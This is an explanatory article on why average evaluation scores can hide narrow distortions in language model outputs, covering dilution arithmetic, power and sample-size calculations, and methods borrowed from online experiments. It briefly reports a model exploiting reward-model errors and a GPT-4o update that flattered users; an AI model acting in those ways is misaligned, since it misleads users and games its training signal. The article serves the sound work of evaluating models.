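# Why average evaluation scores miss narrow distortions in language model outputs

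## Average scores, slices and narrow distortions

Developers judge a new version of a language model largely by evaluations. An evaluation is a set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, and most readers see only the average score. That average can stay almost the same while the model's answers to one kind of prompt get much worse. This is a practical concern because training on human preferences can leave a model with a habit that appears in one context and hardly anywhere else. Such a habit escapes notice mostly for reasons of arithmetic and sampling, and most of the tools for dealing with these problems come from experimental sciences much older than language models.

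### How many prompts become one number

In the simplest kind of evaluation, a grader marks each answer 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The grader may be a person, a program that checks for an exact match, or another language model. The mean of the marks is the share of acceptable answers. This is an aggregate score, a single number that averages a model's results over all the prompts in an evaluation. Marks that allow partial credit are averaged in the same way.

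A slice is a subset of prompts (or of responses) that share a stated property, such as requests for medical advice. Its slice share, written π, is the fraction of all prompts that fall in it. Suppose someone sorts the prompts into k slices that do not overlap and leave nothing out. The aggregate score S is then a weighted mean:

S = π₁m₁ + π₂m₂ + … + πₖmₖ

Here m₁ is the mean score in slice 1, m₂ the mean score in slice 2, and so on, and the shares add up to 1. The formula is exact for any such sorting. If 70% of the prompts are about coding and 30% about history, and a model gets 90% of the coding prompts and 50% of the history prompts right, its aggregate score is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%. If the two shares were swapped, the same model would score 62%.

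An average score depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the model, and whoever assembles the evaluation chooses the mix. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) measured how evenly 36 models performed across the subdomains of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks (public evaluations that many developers share). They then removed questions from subdomains that had too many similar ones and compared the same models' accuracy before and after. On benchmarks where performance had been even, such as the reading test BoolQ, accuracy hardly moved. On PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions where performance had been uneven, accuracy shifted substantially, and often by more than chance would explain.

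Ranking models by aggregate score can mislead in a similar way. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared open-weight models and found that 29.5% of all pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. Some of those reversals are probably due to chance, since models of nearly equal skill swap places easily. Still, we can't safely assume that the better model overall is also better on a given slice.

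A narrow distortion is a systematic change that occurs entirely or almost entirely within a small slice and that the average score hides.

### How preference training can reward a habit in one context

Preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. Then they have the language model write responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers now combine this with other methods, such as rewards for answers that a program can check, but preference training still strongly influences a model's style.

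A language model can learn a narrow habit because the reward model scores the prompt and response together. The same feature of a response can therefore raise the score after one kind of prompt and lower it after another. The reward model's training depends only on the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt. If people happened to favor some feature in recipes, the reward model can learn to favor it there, and its training examples may contain little evidence of what that feature is worth elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an invented reward model that gives high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, including omelettes. A language model that learned to exploit this error could put chocolate in omelettes and still write ordinary answers about tax law.

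Real preference data contain context-bound preferences too. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven datasets for features of responses that predict which one people choose. In PRISM, a collection of conversations that leans toward contested topics, one such feature was a direct and substantive answer to a question about abortion. It occurred in 4% of the data and was associated with an 11-point higher win rate. Other features predicted winning in one dataset and losing in another. Responses with flippant jokes, for example, were more likely to win among Reddit users but less likely to win in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. Movva and colleagues do not claim that these features caused the choices, but a reward model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal.

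Developers also create narrow rewards on purpose, and these can have side effects. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), one such reward made metaphors about goblins more common. The reward applied only under one personality setting, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses.

### A worked example and the terms it needs

Suppose a developer puts a model through a round of preference training. Before training, the model gives acceptable answers to 80% of prompts of every kind. Afterward, it does just as well except on requests for medical advice, a slice containing 2% of the prompts, where 60% of its answers are acceptable. The slice's share of the prompts, π, is 0.02, and the slice effect δ, the change in the score within the slice, is −20 percentage points. The aggregate score falls only from 80% to 79.6%. This is an example of dilution, the shrinking of a slice effect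 when it is averaged with prompts that the change does not affect.

A 2% share is realistic for a topic that people care about. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) estimated that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and even computer programming made up only 4.2%.

The developer never sees the 80% and the 60% directly. They are what an unlimited supply of prompts would show, and an evaluation only estimates them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of the gap between the estimate and the true value that comes from the luck of the draw. For marks of 0 and 1 it is

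√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of acceptable answers and n the number of prompts. At 80% and 1,000 prompts it is about 1.3 percentage points, already three times the fall in the aggregate score. About 95% of such draws give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, here roughly 2.5 points either way. Precision is expensive, because halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

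Now let the developer look at the medical slice alone. A draw of 1,000 prompts contains about 20 medical ones. Say that the old model gives 16 acceptable answers out of 20 on one draw, and that the new model gives 12 out of 20 on another, which happens to match the true shares exactly. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference between the models. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, puts it at about 0.30 here. Two equally good models would show a gap this wide in roughly three comparisons out of ten, so the result gives the developer little reason to worry, even though in this example worry would be right. (A p-value of 0.30 does not mean a 30% chance that the models are equal. It starts from the assumption that they are.)

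A developer who acts on p-values needs a threshold, usually 0.05. This limits the false alarm rate, the probability that a test reports a change when nothing has changed, to about 5% for any single test. Differences that look real can fail to reach significance even on large benchmarks. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalyzed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 exam questions, and compared every pair. After a correction for the 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not statistically significant. These three gaps were 0.8 to 1.3 points. Chandrahas had only the published averages, and a question-by-question comparison might have confirmed some of the three.

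The opposite mistake is to miss a real effect. A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size when the effect is real. In the example, the power of the test on the medical slice is the chance of a p-value below 0.05 if the share of acceptable answers really has fallen from 80% to 60%. Power depends on both the effect and the comparison used to detect it. If the developer runs each model on 1,000 prompts, a comparison of the aggregate scores has about a 90% chance of detecting a six-point fall across all prompts, but almost no chance of detecting the medical distortion.

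*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the same calculation can be run in reverse. For a fixed number of prompts, it gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest effect that a test detects with a chosen power, usually 80%. In Miller's example with 198 questions, this effect is 13.2 percentage points when each model answers each question once, and 7.5 points when each model answers ten times. The extra answers average out some of the randomness in a model's responses, so the test can detect a smaller difference.

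### Three ways to miss a distortion

Suppose the evaluation looked fine, but the developer learns about the bad medical answers from users' complaints. This could have three different explanations, which require different repairs.

One reason an average score can miss a narrow distortion is that the metric does not measure what changed. If a new model's medical answers stayed accurate but became flattering, a grader that checks only facts would give them the same marks as before. Many evaluations are this limited. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that 40.7% relied on exact matching alone. Matching the letter of a multiple-choice answer, for example, does not measure tone.

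An average score can also miss a distortion because the evaluation contains no prompts from the relevant context. The slice's share in the formula is then zero, whatever its share in actual use. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% took their prompts solely from datasets that were easy to get, and only 17.1% made any use of random sampling from a defined range of tasks. The standard error doesn't account for this problem, because it measures only the chance variation in drawing prompts from their source population. If that population differs from what users ask, a small standard error doesn't show that the average score applies to actual use.

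The remaining explanation is noise. The grader marks bad medical answers down, and the evaluation includes medical prompts, but the resulting drop in the average score is too small to distinguish from random variation. This is the situation in the worked example and the main subject of what follows.

Noise is hiding a distortion if the distortion would stand out in the same evaluation with a thousand times as many prompts, drawn and scored the same way. If it would still be missing, the problem is the metric or the choice of prompts, and collecting more data the same way won't fix it. The distinction is slightly less clear in small evaluations, because a random sample of 100 prompts has about a 13% chance of missing a slice that makes up 2% of prompts, though a larger sample would probably include it.

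Noise, a poor metric and missing prompts can all leave a reassuring average, so people often mistake the last two for noise. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger, and it began to withdraw the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the evaluations before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But OpenAI had no evaluation in its release process that tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and the measures in the user trial did not capture it in enough detail. The problem was the metrics rather than noise, so more prompts of the same kind would have made the scores more precise without measuring sycophancy any better.

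Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the others, readers can't tell directly whether an unchanged score means that the model didn't change or that the evaluation was too small to show the change. Adding the usual error bars helps with the aggregate score but can be misleading for a small slice, such as the medical one in the example, which has about 20 prompts. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that the standard formulas work well with thousands of prompts but understate the uncertainty with fewer than a few hundred.

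## How averaging over varied prompts shrinks a narrow effect

In the medical example, the fall from 80% to 79.6% follows directly from the formula for the aggregate score. Write the formula once for the old model and once for the new one, with the same mix of prompts, and subtract. Every slice whose mean score stayed the same drops out, which leaves

change in S = π × δ

In the example, the average changes by 0.02 × (−20) = −0.4 points. This result is exact if the shares stay the same and nothing changes outside the slice. In practice, other scores usually change too, and a gain of about 0.41 points on all the other prompts would offset the medical loss in the average.

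Readers cannot tell from the aggregate alone how a change is spread across prompts. The aggregate also falls by 0.4 points if every kind of answer gets slightly worse, or if 0.5% of prompts lose 80 points each. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) makes a similar point about updates to commercial models, where the same net figure can result from a uniform improvement or from a mixture of gains and losses.

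### What it takes to detect a fall of 0.4 points

Dilution makes the distortion harder to detect because it shrinks the effect but not the noise, which comes from all the prompts. Suppose each model answers n prompts. About πn of them are medical, so the distortion reduces the new model's total number of acceptable answers by about 0.2πn. The chance variation in that total grows only with √n, but it includes variation from prompts on every topic. For a slice effect δ, the ratio of effect to noise is therefore proportional to πδ√n. If π halves, n has to quadruple to keep the ratio the same, so the sample needed to detect a given slice effect in the aggregate grows as 1/π².

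A standard approximation turns this into numbers. To detect a difference between two shares of acceptable answers, p₁ and p₂, with 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors that a difference must reach to be significant, and the extra 0.84 lets a real difference reach it four times out of five. The squared sum is about 7.85. The developer in the example could use the formula in three ways.

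- **Compare the aggregate scores.** Here p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.796. The terms in the square brackets add up to about 0.322, and the squared difference is 0.000016. Each model needs 7.85 × 0.322 / 0.000016, or about 158,000 prompts.
- **Draw prompts at random but compare only the medical ones.** Now p₂ is 0.6, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, and the squared difference is 0.04. That gives 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04 = 78.5, so 79 medical prompts. Only one prompt in 50 is medical, so the developer has to draw about 3,950.
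- **Draw only medical prompts.** The developer needs the same 79 and nothing else.

The next table repeats the calculation for other slice shares. Each entry is the number of prompts per model needed to detect a fall from 80% to 60% within the slice.

| Slice share | Fall in the aggregate | Comparing aggregates | Slice within a random sample | Slice prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 6,500 | 790 | 79 |
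| 2% | 0.4 points | 158,000 | 3,950 | 79 |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 630,000 | 7,900 | 79 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 points | 63 million | 79,000 | 79 |

The gap between 158,000 and 3,950 arises because non-medical prompts add noise to the comparison. Both analyses use a random sample, and the larger one contains far more medical prompts, about 3,160. Over those prompts, the distortion reduces the new model's acceptable answers by about 632. Through luck alone, two equally good models would typically differ by about 36 acceptable answers over the medical prompts, but by about 226 over all 158,000. The distortion is therefore very clear in the medical prompts alone, and much harder to distinguish from luck when the other 154,840 are included.

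Most evaluations are much smaller than this. With 1,000 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference between the two aggregate scores is about 1.8 points. A gap must reach about 3.5 points to be significant, almost nine times the true fall. A gap that large appears about 6% of the time, hardly more than the 5% false alarm rate for two identical models. In about a quarter of those cases, the new model would wrongly appear to be significantly better.

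The 1/π² rule does not apply when both models answer the same prompts and get the same marks on everything outside the slice. The unaffected prompts then add no noise to a prompt-by-prompt comparison, and the sample needed grows only as 1/π. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used such a comparison to detect a fall of 0.3 points with about 20,000 questions. However, 1.3% of the marks changed when they ran the same model twice with identical settings, so some noise remains in practice.

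Their experiments also include a real case that looks like dilution. They tested compressed models, which are cheaper to run but may be less accurate, on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.11 points of accuracy overall (p = 0.21). The clearest loss was on GPQA, a set of hard science questions that made up 4.7% of the total. Accuracy there fell by 1.1 points, which lowers the overall score by only 0.05 points. A test of the worst-hit benchmark, corrected for picking the worst of six, gave a p-value of 0.014. That is suggestive at most, because one p-value this low could easily occur by chance among the 17 model variants they tested.

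Their simulations are more convincing because the true changes are known. In one set, a single benchmark out of as many as 20 lost 1.6 points, and the test for the worst-hit benchmark detected this more often than the test on pooled questions. In another set, every benchmark lost 0.4 points, and the pooled test did best. So averaging works well for finding a small change that affects everything, but poorly for finding a larger change in one place.

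### How online experimenters handle rare features

Companies that run large websites face the same problem in A/B tests, where they split users at random between the current site and a changed version and compare the two groups. Many changes affect only a few users. For example, a better weather forecast in a search engine makes no difference to someone looking for a restaurant. *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) reports that some features trigger in less than 0.1% of traffic. At Microsoft's Bing, rarely triggered features typically changed the overall metrics by less than 0.1%.

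The usual remedy is trigger analysis, in which the company compares only the cases where the feature was active, or would have been active if the user had been in the other group. Its software therefore has to record when the feature would have been active for people who never saw it. Deng and Hu required this analysis for any feature that reached less than 20% of traffic.

Trigger analysis measures the effect on a slice of users, but a company often wants the effect on the whole site too. It can estimate this by multiplying the slice effect by the slice's share of users. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a 10% improvement for 1% of users, which is worth about 0.1% overall. The paper calls this figure approximate because the affected users may not be average. If they spent twice as much as everyone else, a 10% rise in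 their spending would add about 0.2% to the total.

The multiplication can also fail when a metric averages twice, first over each user's sessions (visits to the site) and then over users. In an example from Deng and Hu, a feature helps two users find what they want faster. The first user has two sessions, and the feature saves 100 milliseconds in one, an average of 50 per session. The second has ten sessions, and the feature saves 20 milliseconds in one, an average of 2. The true overall saving is the mean of 50 and 2, which is 26 milliseconds.

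The simple formula gives 18 milliseconds, which is almost a third too low. It multiplies the average saving in a triggered session, (100 + 20)/2 = 60 milliseconds, by the average trigger rate, (1/2 + 1/10)/2 = 0.3. The result is too low because the user who encountered the feature more often also gained more each time, so the effect and the trigger rate are correlated. The missing 8 milliseconds are the covariance between the two. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the covariance is zero.

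The same mistake is possible with a language model. Suppose a developer computes a satisfaction score for each user and then averages the scores. If people who ask mostly medical questions also get the worst medical answers, the overall average will fall by more than π × δ. The formula still works when the developer averages directly over prompts, as in the worked example.

Deng and Hu recommend a method that avoids the separate multiplication. Sessions in which the feature could not have acted should be the same in both groups, so any difference between them is due to chance. The experimenter uses that difference to estimate how much chance contributed to the overall result, then subtracts the estimate. The method was applied to three Bing experiments with 28 to 40 million users each. Where 1.27% of sessions triggered the feature, the variance of the estimated overall effect (the square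 of its standard error) fell to 1.75% of its original value, a reduction that would otherwise require 57 times the traffic. Where 20.8% and 60.4% of sessions triggered it, the variance fell to 14% and 46%.

These figures roughly match a simple calculation. If a feature affects only a share π of cases, and those cases vary about as much as the rest, removing the noise from the unaffected cases should cut the variance to about π times its original value. The metric in the Bing experiments was more complicated than this calculation assumes, so an exact match would be surprising.

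A developer with 79 medical prompts per model can use the same idea. Suppose the slice comparison shows the true 20-point fall, with a 95% margin of about 14 points either way. Multiplying both numbers by the slice share of 0.02 gives an overall fall of 0.4 points with a margin of 0.28. Comparing aggregate scores on 79 random prompts per model would give a margin of about 12.5 points. The developer needs a good estimate of the slice share, which usage records can provide without any answers being graded.

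This precision depends on the assumption that nothing has changed outside the slice. Deng and Hu checked it by looking for effects in sessions that never triggered the feature. They found no significant effects (p-values of 0.23, 0.38 and 0.55), though they note that such a test can never prove their absence. The assumption is plausible for a weather box in a search engine even before testing, but it is much less safe after preference training, which adjusts the same network that answers every other kind of question.

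Developers of language models also have a harder time finding the affected cases. In *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity*, Das, Lee and Sinha (2024) count a case as affected when the old and new systems produce different outputs. For example, if an online shop changes how it orders product photos, a customer sees no difference when both systems choose the same order. Running both systems on every visit would be expensive, so they checked only a sample. This still cut the standard error by 36% on a real testing platform, which is equivalent to having about two and a half times as many observations.

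A language model that samples its answers will often word them differently when it gets the same prompt twice, so different outputs don't show that training changed anything important. The developer has to define the affected prompts in some other way, such as by topic, and that requires some idea of where to look. A website's engineers know when their feature runs because they wrote the rule that triggers it, but nobody writes such a rule for a habit that a model picks up by accident from preference data.

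### Uneven difficulty and the weights in a benchmark

Some of the noise in an average comes from prompts that differ in difficulty. The model from earlier gets 90% of coding prompts and 50% of history prompts right, on an evaluation that is 70% coding. In a random draw of 1,000 prompts, the share of coding prompts will typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points. Each extra point of coding raises the score by 0.4 points, so this variation alone shifts the score by about 0.6 points, which is more than the whole effect of the medical distortion.

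*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the variance of a score into two parts. Data variance comes from differences between questions, and prediction variance comes from randomness in the model's answers to the same question. If all the coding prompts in the example are equally hard, and all the history prompts are too, data variance makes up about a fifth of the total:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance
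0.172 = 0.034 + 0.138

The developer can collect more answers to each prompt, but this reduces only the prediction variance. Fixing the mix at exactly 70% coding removes the data variance in this simple case. With real prompts, some data variance would remain because prompts also differ in difficulty within a subject. Both steps make the 0.4-point effect somewhat easier to see without changing its size.

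The weights in a pooled score can be arbitrary. Kübler and colleagues pooled six benchmarks, each weighted by its number of questions, and there is no reason to think that these weights match the importance of the skills tested. MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, makes up 48% of the pool. IFEval, a test of following instructions, has 541 questions and makes up only 2.1%. If a model lost 20 points on IFEval, its pooled accuracy would fall by only about 0.4 points, almost the same as in the medical example. If each benchmark counted equally, the same loss would lower the average by 3.3 points.

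Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose HARMONY, a measure of whether an average represents its parts. They sort a benchmark's questions into 2 to 20 groups so that the model's predictions are similar within each group. Each group starts with a weight equal to its share of the questions. They then reduce the weight of any group whose accuracy is far from the overall mean, and measure how evenly the remaining weight is spread. The result is between 0 and 1, and is high when many groups of similar size score close to the average.

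Their study found that this number can change while the average hardly moves. As two OLMo 2 models trained on more text, their HARMONY dipped and then rose steadily, but their accuracy changed only slightly. Larger models tended to be more even in the Gemma and OLMo families, but less even in the Qwen and Llama families. These findings are correlations across a modest number of multiple-choice tests.

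However, HARMONY is less useful for a narrow distortion because it also weights groups by size. Suppose a benchmark has nine equal groups that together hold 98% of the questions, and a tenth group that holds the other 2%. If a model gets 80% right in every group, the formula gives 0.98. If accuracy in the small group drops to 60%, HARMONY falls only to 0.95. A subset this small may also not get its own group. Uzunoğlu and colleagues say that HARMONY should complement scores for individual subdomains, and those scores are essential for narrow distortions.

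A more direct approach is to report results by category and include extra prompts from the categories that matter most. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends both, drawing the extra prompts from cases already known to be difficult. A developer who adds prompts this way has to give each category its original weight when calculating an overall score. Otherwise a test that is half medical prompts would show a 10-point fall, far more than the average user would experience.

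### Whether a small average change is a small harm

Dilution is arguably what an average should do, since a change that affects few people should count for little. Kohavi and colleagues argue that metrics "should be diluted by their segment size" because a team can easily improve results for a small segment and then announce an impressive percentage. A team can also attract clicks to its own feature by taking them from the rest of the page. Deng and Hu add that a company needs the overall effect to decide whether a feature is worth its cost, or to compare the work of different teams.

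This argument is sound when the question is how many answers got worse. In a million prompts, the medical distortion produces about 4,000 extra unacceptable answers, however the developer groups them. If another version of the model had the same distortion but fixed 10,000 equally serious errors elsewhere, it would be strange to reject it because of its medical answers alone.

Even by this standard, 0.4 points is not obviously negligible. Kohavi and colleagues report that successful Bing experiments usually improved key metrics by 0.1% to 1.0% after dilution. A fall from 80% to 79.6% is a relative loss of 0.5%, which is in the middle of that range, so it would presumably matter too.

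The argument also depends on the errors being equally serious. Suppose, for illustration, that a bad medical answer does 50 units of harm and any other bad answer does one. In 1,000 prompts, the old model gives 4 bad answers on medicine and 196 on other topics, which do 396 units of harm. The new model gives 8 and 196, which do 596. The harm rises by about half, while the number of bad answers rises by only 2%.

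Changing how answers are marked can fix part of this problem. In 2004 Amazon used automated tests to choose what to show on its home page, and a credit card offer kept winning the top position even though very few people clicked on it. According to Kohavi and colleagues, it won because each sale was so profitable. Amazon was averaging the money it expected to earn, so a rare but valuable event could count for a lot. Someone evaluating a language model could likewise give a dangerous answer a much lower mark than a clumsy one. But it is hard to agree on how much lower, and large penalties for rare events make the average noisier.

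Who bears the harm also matters. If the 4,000 extra bad answers were spread evenly over a million prompts, people would get one more for every 250 questions they asked, and few would notice. The distortion in the example gives the same average score, but someone who asks ten medical questions gets, on average, four bad answers instead of two. Whether that is worse overall is partly a moral question, though it is clearly worse for people who rely on the model for medical advice.

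Finally, an average taken now can miss later effects. For features that affect a user's subsequent visits, Deng and Hu recommend keeping every session after the first trigger in the analysis. Similarly, a person who gets bad advice from a language model may act on it or base later questions on it, but the evaluation scores only the original answer. The slice's share of use can also change. If medical questions grew from 2% to 10% of use, the same distortion would lower the average by 2 points, with no further change in the model.

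## How many prompts a slice needs before a distortion can be detected

A developer who draws only medical prompts needs about 79 per model to detect the fall from 80% to 60%. That number depends on the size of the fall, the score before training, and how reliably the developer wants to catch the change. It holds only if the developer chose the slice before seeing any results. Someone who tests many slices needs a stricter threshold, and so more prompts.

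### The sample-size formula and its terms

The formula behind the 79, written for any threshold and any power, is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

Here n is the number of slice prompts each model answers, and the two models answer different prompts. The false alarm rate sets z₁, which was 1.96 earlier, and the power sets z₂, which was 0.84. Raising the power to 90% changes z₂ to 1.28 and increases n by about a third. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% changes z₁ to 2.58 and increases n by about half.

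The square brackets contain the variance of a single mark under the old model plus the variance under the new one. Each variance, p(1 − p), is largest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and drops to 0.0475 at 5% or 95%, so marks that are nearly always the same have little noise. The slice effect δ is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed.

The next table gives n for 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate. The baseline is the old model's rate of whatever the grader counts. The rate rises from the 5% baseline and falls from the 50% and 80% baselines.

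| Baseline in the slice | 5-point change | 10-point change | 20-point change | 40-point change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 432 | 138 | 47 | 15 |
| 50% | 1,560 | 385 | 91 | 17 |
| 80% | 1,090 | 291 | 79 | 20 |

A grader that looks for one specific fault can detect a change with fewer prompts if the old model almost never showed that fault, because a baseline close to zero has little noise. Detecting a rise in the fault from 5% to 25% takes 47 prompts, about half as many as detecting a fall from 50% to 30% in a general measure of quality. But the developer has to know which fault to look for, and the grader will miss all others.

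### What 20 prompts can detect

With the 20 or so medical prompts per model from a random draw of 1,000, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(0.40/20), or about 14 percentage points. The true fall of 20 points is therefore only 1.41 standard errors. The measured fall must be at least 1.96 standard errors to be significant, so sampling error must add another 0.55, which happens about 29% of the time. A developer who finds no significant fall has learned very little, since the check misses a real fall of this size about seven times in ten.

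Even 29% is optimistic, because it relies on an approximation that is poor for small counts. With Fisher's exact test, the power is about 19%, calculated by adding up the probabilities of all pairs of scores that give a p-value below 0.05. The exact test is conservative, and it needs roughly 90 prompts per model to reach 80% power.

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) described the same problem in older language benchmarks. In their example, 65% of people prefer one of two dialogue systems. A study with 100 people detects the preference more than 80% of the time, but a study with 25 people detects it only about 30% of the time. They also estimated the smallest improvements that could be reliably detected on benchmarks popular at the time. On SST-2, a test of movie-review sentiment with 1,821 sentences, a new model had to beat the best existing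 one by about 1.0 point to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The papers in their survey that claimed a record on SST-2 had improved on their baselines by an average of 0.57 points. They estimated that only 46% of the improvements they collected came from comparisons with adequate power.

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. Card and colleagues point out that significant findings from small samples tend to exaggerate the true effect and sometimes get its direction wrong. In the medical slice, with 20 prompts per model, no gap smaller than 25 points can be significant under Fisher's test. If the old model gets 16 right, the new one has to get 9 or fewer for the fall to be significant, a gap of at least 35 points. The true fall is 20 points, so any significant result would overstate it, and a larger follow-up would make the problem seem to have shrunk.

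Solving the formula for δ gives the minimum detectable effect:

δ = (z₁ + z₂) × √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

Because p₂ depends on δ, the developer has to try a few values or solve a quadratic. From a baseline of 80%, the minimum detectable effect is about 40 points with 20 prompts per model, 18 points with 100, and 5 points with 1,000. With 20 prompts, the share of acceptable medical answers would have to halve for the test to detect the drop reliably.

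Slices this small are common in current evaluations. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested whether AI agents that operate a person's apps pass on private information to the wrong people. In 75 of the 117 scenarios, a vague request invites oversharing; in 24, the recipient should not see the information; and in 18, private items sit next to what the task needs. The agents leaked something in 68% of scenarios on average. If the results for two agents were independent, the formula would give a minimum detectable effect of about 18 points for the full set and 42 points for the 18 scenarios. Among agents that were good at the tasks themselves, leakage varied by 84 points, a difference large enough to detect even in a small sample. Goel and Gurevych advise treating comparisons between the three types as descriptive, partly because many scenarios fit more than one type.

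The number of prompts in a slice can also overstate how many of them bear on the question. In *KAISEN* (2026), Roy, Girmachew and Chavan simulated patients and audited models that predict disease. They measured how far apart patient groups were in their rates of caught cases and false alarms. Only patients who have the disease can reveal a missed case, so a group of several hundred may contain just a few dozen useful ones. When they compared age groups, the smallest group had about 30 such patients. With a reference rate of 30%, the minimum detectable effect is

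2.80 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 30) = 0.33

or 33 points. The gap they observed was 11 points, and it was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. Roy and colleagues conclude that this does not show that the models treat age groups alike. The floor is only a rough guide, however. The gap between richer and poorer neighborhoods was below its own floor, yet it was significant for all 16 diseases, probably because the test pooled three simulated cohorts and could draw on the larger groups too.

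If 20 of 80 medical prompts describe an emergency, a test of whether the model recommends urgent care has a sample of 20 prompts.

### From slice prompts to total prompts

The earlier totals for a random sample covered only a 20-point fall from a baseline of 80%. The next table adds other falls from that baseline, again per model.

| Fall within the slice | Slice prompts | Total at a 10% share | Total at a 1% share | Total at a 0.1% share |
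|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,090 | 10,900 | 109,000 | 1.09 million |
| 10 points | 291 | 2,910 | 29,100 | 291,000 |
| 20 points | 79 | 790 | 7,900 | 79,000 |
| 40 points | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

These totals contain the required number of slice prompts on average, so about half of all random samples of that size will contain fewer. For a slice that makes up 1% of prompts, the developer needs about 9,400 prompts, instead of 7,900, to have a 95% chance of getting at least 79 from the slice.

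A small evaluation may contain no prompts from the slice at all. Each random prompt misses the slice with probability 1 − π, so the chance that all n prompts miss it is

(1 − π)ⁿ

If a slice makes up 0.1% of prompts, an evaluation of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no prompts from it. A 95% chance of drawing at least one requires about 3,000 prompts. One prompt is rarely enough to reveal a distortion, because the model may well answer it acceptably. If 40% of answers in the slice are bad, a bad answer from it turns up about four times in 10,000 prompts, and the developer needs about 7,500 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing one.

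The same calculation shows which failure rates a clean result can rule out. Suppose a grader checks n answers for dangerous medical advice and finds none. If the true rate of dangerous advice is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once q exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this "rule of three", zero failures in n independent trials are still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 3/n.

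With 20 clean answers, the true failure rate could still be about 15% (the exact figure is 13.9%). With 79, it could be nearly 4%. To rule out a rate above 1%, the developer needs about 300 clean answers from the slice. If the slice makes up 0.1% of prompts, collecting that many takes about 300,000 random prompts. The rule applies only to prompts like the ones in the test, and it assumes that the grader would have noticed a failure.

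### Discounting small groups

One response to these numbers is to allow larger gaps in smaller groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, studied programs that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They wanted a fairness rule that could cover a huge number of overlapping groups. Under their rule, the gap between a group's approval rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the group's share of the population, must stay below a fixed limit.

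This definition dilutes distortions in small slices because it multiplies each slice's gap by the slice's share. Under the new model, 60% of medical answers are acceptable, compared with 79.6% of all answers. Multiplying that 19.6-point gap by the medical slice's share of 0.02 gives only 0.39 points. If the limit were 2 points, a slice with a 2% share could never break the rule, even if the model got every answer in it wrong.

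Kearns and colleagues explain that the rule has to allow for both small groups and small gaps because statistical estimation is limited. The gap in a tiny group is hard to measure, but the discounted gap is easier. With 20 medical prompts, the standard error of the slice score is about 11 points, and multiplying by the discount factor of 0.02 reduces it to 0.22 points. An auditor can therefore estimate the discounted gaps of all groups to within a given margin without collecting a separate large sample for each.

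However, the discount shrinks the gap and its error by the same factor, so the gap is just as hard to tell apart from zero. The discount only changes how large a gap must be for the rule to treat it as serious. This is reasonable for someone who has to check thousands of groups and wants to limit the total number of unfair decisions, but it works poorly for a slice that someone has named because mistakes there are dangerous, since a large gap may look small after the discount.

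### Why the usual error bars fail in small slices

People usually combine the standard error formula with a normal distribution, or bell curve. This works for large samples because the average of many independent marks is approximately normal, whatever the distribution of individual marks. With 20 marks, the score can take only 21 values, and its distribution is lopsided when the true rate is close to 0% or 100%. The formula also estimates uncertainty from the observed score, so an unusually high score comes with an unusually small error bar.

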